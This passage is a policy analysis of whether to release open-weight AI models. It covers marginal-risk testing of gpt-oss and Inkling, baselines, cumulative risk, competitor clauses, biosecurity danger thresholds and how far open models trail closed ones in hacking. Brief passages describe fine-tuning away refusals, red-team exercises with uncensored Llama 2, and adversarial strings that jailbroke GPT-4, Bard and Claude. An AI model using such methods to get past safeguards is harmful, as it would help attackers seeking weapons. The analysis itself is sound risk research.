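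Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already public, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study is much better evidence than a count of refusals, but its estimate of the added risk has errors in both directions. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. They also used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

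The biology comparison with o3 needs more caution. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. This effectively assumes that the safeguards on closed models don't work. For an attacker who can't get past them, gpt-oss adds more than the comparison suggests. The comparison with other open models doesn't have this problem, because anyone could already download those.

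In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) points to a less comforting fact in the same results. On the tacit knowledge test, the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Both readings are right, because the release added little to abilities that were already high.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI measured the risk against a changing baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Because each company decides whether to test its own models this way, the public can learn little from the method about companies that don't use it.

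### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines took a similar approach in 2026 for two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the world's most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Its own staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge. They also tested the models with direct requests for harmful content, attempts to misuse them as agents with tools, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

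Four outside organisations then had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. If only misuse can be catastrophic, Apollo's work is not relevant and Handshake's work covers serious harm of a different kind, so the case for release rests mostly on FAR.AI's tests and the company's own. The testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where safeguards were the issue, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

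Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions performed comparably to existing open models and gave no new uplift. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks themselves, which Thinking Machines doesn't describe doing. This difference may matter less than it seems, since most of the improvement OpenAI saw in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

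Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This is sensible because a model can add risk by being cheaper or simpler to use, even if its best answers are no better. But the company reports its conclusions without the scores, so readers can't tell how close "comparable" is.

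### Added to what?

These assessments depend on the baseline, the set of tools that people are assumed to have already. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that AI developers do not consistently state which baseline they use. Two companies using different baselines could get the same test scores for the same model and still disagree about whether it adds much risk.

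If the baseline is the internet and a library, the analyst measures the risk added by AI as a whole, and a capable model may look dangerous even if ten similar models are available. If the baseline is closed models, the result depends on how well their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work well, but an analyst shouldn't assume they are useless either. If the baseline is open models that people can already download, the analyst measures only the risk that this release would add.

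The right baseline also depends on the attacker. A lone extremist has fewer alternatives than a state, and may know of only one or two models and not know how to trick a closed one. Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing, since they often leave these assumptions unstated. Wallace and colleagues do specify their attacker, but he is a well-funded expert, very different from the novice in OpenAI's definition of High biological risk. They treat their result as an upper limit on what a novice could do. That is reasonable for the model's ability, but it doesn't establish which other models a novice would have found and used.

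*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts safety-critical industries, which set acceptable levels of risk against a stable baseline, with AI developers, who share no common baseline and often measure themselves against competitors.

The most recent baseline is the right one for a developer who wants to know what effect publishing a model will have, because it makes little sense to blame a release for capabilities people already had. But that baseline doesn't measure how dangerous the world has become, and a policy based on it alone can go badly wrong.

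### How small steps add up

Suppose a rule lets a developer publish any model that raises the annual risk of a catastrophe by no more than a tenth over the previous release. Ten releases, each just within the limit, would multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1^10) without anyone breaking the rule.

Suppose also that the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills 30 million people, as Covid-19 did, and that its chance starts at 0.1% a year. After ten releases the chance is 0.26%, which means about 48,000 more expected deaths every year. The first release accounts for only 3,000 of them. (Even 3,000 deaths a year is a lot to describe as a small step, which is a reason to state added risk in absolute terms as well as percentages.)

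A stricter limit on each step wouldn't solve this, because twenty releases that each add just under 5% lead to the same result. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and adds that several developers taking small steps at once will raise the total risk faster than any one of them would. It suggests limiting how fast the risk grows, though its author hasn't seen anyone propose this.

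Supporters of the method have noticed the problem too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small marginal risks could add up until developers accidentally release something unacceptably dangerous. Wallace and colleagues gave much the same warning about their own approach and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Still, the total rises only if each model is more dangerous than the last. Ten equally capable models don't multiply the risk by 2.6, because a terrorist needs only one of them. Better defences could also reduce the risk between releases. The arithmetic applies only while open models keep improving and defences don't keep up, which is possible but not certain.

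The misuse-only assumption also helps the framework, because judging a release by what it adds makes much more sense for misuse than for accidents. *Marginal Risk is BS* compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic by accident, whose staff excuse themselves because another laboratory is equally careless. This is a terrible excuse because the second laboratory adds nearly as much danger as the first. One has an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21% chance between them. If AI systems might escape human control, each new system could similarly be another chance for disaster. But an open model that only helps people do harm is more like a second copy of a dangerous book, which adds little danger when the first is already available.

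### Clauses about rivals

Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that AI companies had published by October 2025. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated, some more clearly than others, that they might take competitors' models into account when judging their own.

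OpenAI's clause, the most detailed, allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. As of 2025, Anthropic's version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

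If anyone can download a dangerous model, keeping strict filters on a similar closed one may inconvenience customers without stopping attackers. Williams and colleagues reply that, for misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They say these conditions may fail. Switching may not be easy if attackers need their own hardware to run the rival's model, and they think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

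A company also has to judge its rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to assume the worst about them. If it misjudges the rival and relaxes its own safeguards, others may treat its model as the new baseline, so that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

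These clauses mostly concern safeguards on models that a company still controls. Publishing the weights is a bigger step, and OpenAI's conditions would seem to rule it out for a model at its High level. If a rival has published a dangerous model, OpenAI can easily run a hosted service with better safeguards, but it could hardly claim better safeguards for published weights of its own, because anyone could remove the model's refusals.

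### Fixed dates and the burden of proof

Defenders of the framework can answer the problem of small steps by measuring added risk from a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such historical standards from assessments of what each new model adds. Some biosecurity researchers would set their thresholds relative to the tools of 2021. If the limit were a total increase in risk of 50% since the chosen date, the first four releases in the example above would pass and the fifth would fail.

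A fixed date creates a different problem over time. Once somebody has published a model above the limit, the rule still blocks every later model of the same strength, including those that would give attackers nothing new. Blocking those models deprives the public of their benefits without making anyone safer. NTIA wanted to avoid this kind of unduly strict treatment.

It would be better to use both baselines. Governments could cap the total rise in risk since a fixed date and count the risk each release adds toward that cap. Once the total reached the cap, developers could release only models that added no risk. Better DNA screening or faster software patching could lower the total and make room for other releases. This would require a shared baseline and someone with the authority to enforce it, and neither exists. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when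 to release advanced weights.

Defenders also argue that a rule based on added risk directs the most scrutiny to the models that need it most. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and less for those further behind. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while the risks of frontier models may be unfamiliar. But Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, since users can keep fine-tuning it. Developers would need to repeat the comparison and leave some margin for improvements they can't foresee.

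The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of added risk too weak in most areas, and an advocate of openness may conclude that critics should produce better evidence before anyone holds a model back. Someone more worried about an irreversible mistake will want the developer to prove that the model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If so, a developer who had to prove safety could not currently publish a powerful model.

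Judging each release by the risk it adds gives developers less to prove. A developer only has to show that its model is no more useful to attackers than one they can already download, and tests can support that claim reasonably well, as they did for gpt-oss. The first open model with a dangerous new ability has nothing comparable to be tested against, so its developer would need much stronger evidence to release the weights and should otherwise keep them closed.

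NTIA's caution about restrictions is compatible with this. A government might reasonably want good evidence about the risk before it bans a whole class of models, and a company should want the same before it publishes a particular one. Only the company has the weights before release, so outsiders can't supply that evidence in time unless the company gives them access.

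## The case for withholding above a danger threshold

Many biosecurity researchers would keep a model closed once it could help an amateur start a pandemic, however useful it might be otherwise. They don't think a comparison with existing models should settle whether to publish a new one. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and a co-founder of SecureBio, has argued for years that society should limit access to the ability to start a pandemic. He first made this argument about virus research and DNA synthesis, before chatbots were much help in biology, and later applied it to open weights.

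### A few attackers and a very large harm

Esvelt (2022) argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that even a fairly mild pandemic virus, like the one behind Covid-19, can kill more people than any nuclear device and would be far easier for terrorists to obtain. He considered neither a deliberate pandemic nor a large nuclear war especially likely, but argued that we "cannot tolerate a tiny chance" of either.

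This principle rules out too much if taken literally, since even a biology textbook adds a tiny chance of catastrophe. It is more useful with numbers. If a model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, that amounts to 30,000 expected deaths a year, which is very hard to justify. If it adds a one-in-a-million chance, that amounts to 30 expected deaths a year, and the ordinary benefits of a good model could easily outweigh them. Small probabilities matter because a pandemic is so severe, but anyone arguing for withholding a model still has to show that the added probability isn't minute.

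Esvelt's answer depends on how many people could carry out an attack. Esvelt (2021) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people soon might. A year later he estimated that about 30,000 people had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. He based this on the some 2,500 virology doctorates awarded in the United States over 20 years, estimating that at least three times as many scientists in related fields could do the same work and that the United States trained about a third of the world's total. These people lacked knowledge of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic.

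An AI tutor could add to the 30,000 people able to start a pandemic. Suppose that one in a million of those able to do so would try in any given year. With 30,000 people, the world could expect an attempt about every 33 years. If a published model gave the ability to another three million, it could expect about three attempts a year. These figures are invented, but they show why the average user's gain is a poor measure of the danger. A virologist may learn nothing from the model, and most other users would never consider an attack. Nearly all the added risk comes from the few people who want to start a pandemic and previously couldn't.

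Esvelt expects these people to be extremists rather than governments. A state has little use for a weapon that spreads slowly and can't be aimed, although a rogue state might want one as a deterrent. He worries most about people who want mass death for its own sake, because threats of punishment won't stop them. His example is Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme. The programme caused no known deaths, so even a skilled fanatic can fail, but Esvelt argues that someone with Endo's training and resources could get much further today.

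If he is right about who the attackers are, open-weight advocates' argument that states can steal models or train their own is weaker in biology.

Esvelt's remaining premise is that defences against a pandemic are slow. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the omicron variant infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. A vaccine ready in 100 days, the aim of some current programmes, would therefore come too late for many people. He wants DNA synthesis companies everywhere to screen their orders, which he estimates could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He also wants routine sequencing to catch new outbreaks, reliable protective equipment for essential workers, and germicidal lights in buildings. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) similarly calls for layered defences now that scientists have used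 AI to produce novel viruses.

Esvelt would restrict dangerous knowledge until defences exist. Mark Zuckerberg wants some of the same defences, but he would publish models while governments are still building those defences. Waiting is safer, but it works only if the restriction lasts for years and governments use that time to build the defences.

Gopal, Helm-Burger, Esvelt and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They ran an exercise in which volunteers posing as bioterrorists got much more help from a version of Meta's Llama 2 without refusals than from the ordinary one. They noted that societies don't share access to nuclear reactors, even though outsiders might improve the designs, and argued that beyond some level of destructive power, the benefits of sharing a technology don't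 justify the predictable misuse. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level, but that future ones would. They said they regretted the finding because they make open-source software themselves.

All of this concerns people who use AI to do harm, so it still applies if misuse is the only catastrophic risk. That assumption also removes Ryan Greenblatt's main reason for favouring release.

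### Getting the benefits another way

The argument also applies outside biology. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and 21 co-authors (2023), accepts that open release had done more good than harm up to then, but argues that some models likely to arrive soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". The danger might come from a model's help with weapons or with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Publication could become acceptable later, once society had better defences or developers had better safeguards.

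Seger and her co-authors chose to write about "highly capable" models rather than "frontier" ones because the frontier moves, and a model that could help kill tens of thousands of people doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Supporters of judging each release by its added risk would usually test a model less intensively if it was well behind the best closed models, but Seger and her co-authors would still want caution if its abilities were dangerous in themselves.

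They also looked for ways to provide what people want from open weights without releasing them. Outside researchers and auditors could have deeper access to a closed model than ordinary customers do. Developers could organise secure collaborations with scientists elsewhere, and could give the public more say in how they build and govern AI. They concede that these substitutes have shortcomings. The biggest is probably that somebody has to grant the access and can later take it away. An auditor with good access may learn as much as one who has downloaded the weights, but these substitutes don't help a small country that wants a model nobody can switch off.

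For biology, several organisations want options between releasing model weights openly and refusing all access. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) suggested that US government agencies might host certain models and check users' identities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked the government for policies on sharing the weights of biological AI models with worrying abilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) plans to define risk tiers for models and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological abilities by default. The article leaves open whether some abilities warrant firm limits on access, but an unrestricted download could not meet its proposed standard.

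### The parts of a threshold

A developer or government needs a capability threshold to turn this argument into a rule. The threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards or keeps the weights closed. Zhang describes company safety policies as if-then commitments, in which the company takes a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain level.

A complete threshold has four parts. The first is a threat scenario, such as a science graduate with no laboratory training trying to make a known virus. The second is a level of ability, perhaps enough help for that person to succeed where they would otherwise fail. The third is a test of whether the model has reached that level. The fourth is the consequence of reaching it, which might be stronger filters, access for verified customers only, or no public release.

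OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording in force in April 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | They can "create known biological or chemical threats" |
| Anthropic, lower (CB-1) | People "with basic technical backgrounds" | They can make or obtain, and deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
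| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work | The expert develops a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model completes the engineering or synthesis alone |
| Anthropic, upper (CB-2) | Attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | They can make and deploy weapons with damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" |

The two levels correspond to Esvelt and colleagues' distinction between lowering the barriers to known weapons and raising the maximum harm a weapon can do. The lower thresholds concern how many people can attack, and the upper ones mostly concern how much harm an attack can do.

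The two lower thresholds look alike, but a model could cross one and not the other. A model crosses OpenAI's if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. The fixed date keeps the standard from loosening as chatbots become normal. Anthropic's threshold is that the model can "significantly help", with no stated baseline. It covers only weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the help has to extend to deploying them. Read literally, OpenAI's threshold also covers a known poison that might kill a handful of people.

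Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated these thresholds as crossed without being sure. In 2023 Anthropic predicted that models might give serious help to bioweapon makers within two or three years. In May 2025 it provisionally declared, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had passed the lower threshold. Later that year OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached the High threshold, but treated the model as though it had.

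### Anthropic's trouble with its own wording

By April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic no longer thought its lower threshold was specific enough to apply with confidence. The company wrote in the document it published with Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", but it kept treating the model as past the threshold.

The upper threshold caused the opposite problem. Anthropic wrote that the threshold's wording, taken at face value, would cover "many models already", because they give significant help to teams working on new weapons. Anthropic considered this reading too literal, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. Zhang reports that two months earlier, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop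 weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned then that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

One problem is that Anthropic's policy no longer fixes the test in advance. Earlier versions named the evaluations that would show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The 2026 version calls for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This is more honest than relying on a precise score from a test nobody trusts, but it lets the company decide what is compelling after it has built a product it wants to sell.

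A company with a hosted model can respond to this uncertainty by adding filters. If they turn out to be too cautious, they will have inconvenienced some biologists. A company deciding whether to publish weights can't add filters that will last, so it has to choose between releasing and withholding the model while still unsure. Vague wording therefore leaves more room for a bad decision.

### A lower line for open weights

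Tse and colleagues argue in their 2026 framework that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one. Some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models, so the proposal comes partly from a developer it would restrict.

Supporters of withholding argue partly from the fact that people can modify an open model. A host can assess its model as customers will use it, with instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. A developer that publishes the weights has to assess the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from them. Two models might therefore get the same score as released, but only the open one might become dangerous after further training.

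They also consider who can reach the model, distinguishing ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A host can refuse access to some of these groups, but all of them can download a public model. A professional team can then remove the safeguards and share the result, so less capable groups don't need to modify the model themselves.

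Anterola and colleagues have a simple way to express the effect of access. They multiply the harm expected from a model by an exposure number that depends on how the developer releases it. The number is 1 for a public hosted service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights:

expected harm under a release method = exposure number × expected harm under public hosted access

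Suppose a government would tolerate a certain amount of expected harm, and releasing a model's weights triples its expected harm compared with offering it as a hosted service. The weights could then be released only if the model's expected harm as a hosted service was at most a third of the tolerated amount. Nobody has measured the true multiplier. Anterola and colleagues make clear that the values they use in their calculations for cyberattacks are guesses.

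These two reasons can overlap. If a company tests its hosted model with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with o3, it is already testing something close to the modified version. The open model then needs a lower danger threshold only because more people can use it unsupervised and users will keep finding ways to improve it.

The gap also depends on how good the hosted safeguards are. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all of a set of dangerous biology requests, while the least cautious refused under 10%. Every open-weight model refused less than half, and users could remove those refusals. Open weights therefore give an attacker much more than the most careful hosts do, but may give hardly anything more than a careless host does. Careless hosts need a stricter limit too.

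Esvelt and colleagues proposed a rule that doesn't require putting a number on any of this. Developers would test the model twice, once with its safeguards and once after fine-tuning to remove them. If only the second version crossed the threshold, a standard might bar open release but still allow a hosted service. This seems the most practical version of the lower line, since developers can run the tests before release and auditors can repeat them.

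### Can the tests bear the weight?

A danger threshold is only as reliable as the test used to apply it. One known weakness of biology tests is that once most new models outscore the experts, a high score no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. By mid-2025, several models were outscoring expert virologists on what Greenblatt considered the best public test, but in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* he put the chance that one of them, o3, was past the danger level at only about 35%.

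The other weakness is that a score may not predict harm. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of one later stage. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with the hands-on work of preparing and delivering a weapon.

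Because the probabilities multiply, a test that covers only some stages could overstate or understate the danger. An attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of the six stages has about a 1.6% chance overall. A model that makes planning certain to succeed only doubles that to 3.1%, even though it would get a top score on a planning test. A model that raises every stage to 75% lifts the overall chance to about 18%, more than 11 times the original, though it might score lower on the same test. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence in biology was too thin to support any numerical threshold, but they attempted one for cyberattacks.

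Biosecurity researchers know about this problem. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a long review of the gap between test scores and real danger. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's effort to move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it increases someone's ability to cause harm. SecureBio accepts that dangerous ability is unlikely to appear as "a single, clear line". It wants independent evaluators to run the same tests in the same way on every model, so that the scores are at least comparable.

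Standard tests won't show whether a novice could succeed in a real laboratory, but they could still serve as a first screen. If a model does badly even after skilled people have fine-tuned it for the task, it probably can't guide anyone through making a weapon, and its developer could release it without much more biology testing. A model that does well would need slower and more expensive trials with people before release. Some harmless models would stay closed for months during these trials, but for biology that delay seems acceptable given the possible harm.

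### Benefits, rivals and models that look equally dangerous

A threshold measures only danger, and two models with the same biological ability could differ enormously in how useful they are. A stricter rule will also block more legitimate work. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, asked AI models to check the facts in his review. Nearly all of them refused because of the subject, so he finished the job by hand. An open model with its refusals removed would have helped him.

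Verified access could solve Turner's problem without publishing anything, because he is easy to identify as a biosecurity researcher. It would do less for a capable scientist at an institution the host has never heard of. Supporters of thresholds have to accept some losses of this kind, and they do so because they consider a pandemic worse.

Gopal and colleagues proposed a more flexible rule, under which a developer that published weights, or failed to prevent their theft, would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe that followed, whoever carried it out. The law would require the developer to insure against this liability. Insurance would cost almost nothing for a model with no biological ability and a great deal for a dangerous one. A developer that thought the benefits were worth more than the premium could still publish the weights.

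No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed 30 million people. If each life is worth $1 million to $10 million, the range Greenblatt used, the damages would be $30 trillion to $300 trillion, and the lower figure is roughly the annual output of the US economy. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of such a catastrophe would justify a premium of $30 billion to $300 billion a year, which would amount to a ban for anyone giving a model away. Gopal and colleagues allow for a cap on liability, as American law has for nuclear power, but the public would then bear the risk above the cap and the premium would no longer reflect it. The insurer would also have to estimate the probability that Anterola and colleagues found they couldn't estimate. Insurance might work better for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars.

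Rival developers are a harder problem for this position. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open ones by only about four months. A company that withholds a model on its own may therefore delay an attacker by months, while the defences Esvelt wants would take years. His argument is much stronger for a limit that binds every serious developer than for restraint by one company. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model as dangerous as one that another company has withheld. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it, though they acknowledge that an oversight body would have to enforce it.

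A threshold can also treat two equally capable models alike when they deserve different decisions, for example because one may run on a laptop and the other only in a data centre. A weak model can also do damage that a biology threshold would miss. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes how researchers used the weights of two modest open models to find strings of characters that also made GPT-4, Bard and Claude comply with harmful requests.

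Tse and colleagues answer part of this objection by basing the threshold not only on the model's ability but also on where people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could cope. A model might become acceptable to release only after DNA companies tighten their screening, for example. But open weights can spread to any country, so a developer would have to judge the model by conditions where screening is worst.

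They also replace the single line with three zones. The developer publishes models in the green zone, suspends release of those in the red, and chooses something in between for those in the yellow, such as access for vetted researchers. This leaves enough room for judgement that the threshold works less like a ban and more like a point at which the developer has to start justifying its decisions. That makes it similar to judging each release by the risk it adds, and both approaches would keep the first model with a dangerous new biological ability closed.

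A fixed danger threshold would block the release of a second model above it even after someone else had published the first. Supporters can say that a model that is cheaper to run or better known will reach people the first one missed. That may be true of a particular model, but the developer would have to compare the two to find out, and a threshold alone doesn't require them to.

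## Does withholding a model matter if other developers release theirs?

Withholding a dangerous model delays opportunistic attackers only until someone else releases the weights of an equally capable one. The best closed models have so far stayed ahead of the best open-weight ones, so one way to estimate the delay is to count the months between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it.

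### How far open models trail

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Its internal tests had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

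The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest tasks are suited to someone like a data analyst, and the hardest need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February.

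The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the network. An open model can therefore be close to the frontier on single skills but much further behind on a sustained attack.

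Open models were also cheaper. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. These figures use advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

AISI is less confident in the network result because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI didn't try to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results couldn't show whether open models would match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and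 GPT-5.5, had made in April.

They came close within months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 that July. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.3 came next, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it.

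Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, give a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, partly because they counted back from mid-October rather than from the day Z.ai released it. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and publishes an index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on that index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores rest on only a few tests. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models could take over a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

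The best current estimate is that open models lag the best closed models by about four months in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculated this average for January to May 2026 from an index that combines many tests. In October 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of about three months. The true gap may be somewhat wider, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. None of these figures measures the lag in biology.

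The delay also depends on which developer withholds its model. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its best model, attackers might get its abilities four to seven months early. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If it had withheld the model, attackers would have waited only 41 days, until Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July.

### Whom does withholding delay?

A delay is useful if it holds up attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. Each group looks for a substitute for the withheld model, such as stolen weights, a rival's open model or access bought through an intermediary. A group's chance of finding one in any given month doesn't depend on how long it has already looked.

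If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, it waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has nothing after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the group access immediately. Release therefore adds this much to the capability it could expect to have at time t:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. Release adds the most to groups that would otherwise have waited longest.

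Suppose sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, an average wait of six months. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteers who maintain software, find them at a rate of 0.5 a year, an average wait of two years. Opportunistic attackers cannot find a substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), release adds the following amounts.

| Time since the decision | Sophisticated attackers (λ = 2) | Defenders (λ = 0.5) | Opportunistic attackers (λ = 0) |
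|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 |

At one year, release adds more than four times as much to defenders as to sophisticated attackers, because most of those attackers would have found a model by then anyway. This quantifies the advocates' argument that determined attackers would get a model regardless, but that argument leaves out opportunistic attackers, who gain the full amount.

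Under different assumptions, release can easily help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. With the same two rates but a model that is five times as useful to the attackers, Commey finds that release adds 0.68 to the attackers and 0.61 to defenders. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes faster, at 1.5 a year against the attackers' 0.2, and release adds 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to defenders.

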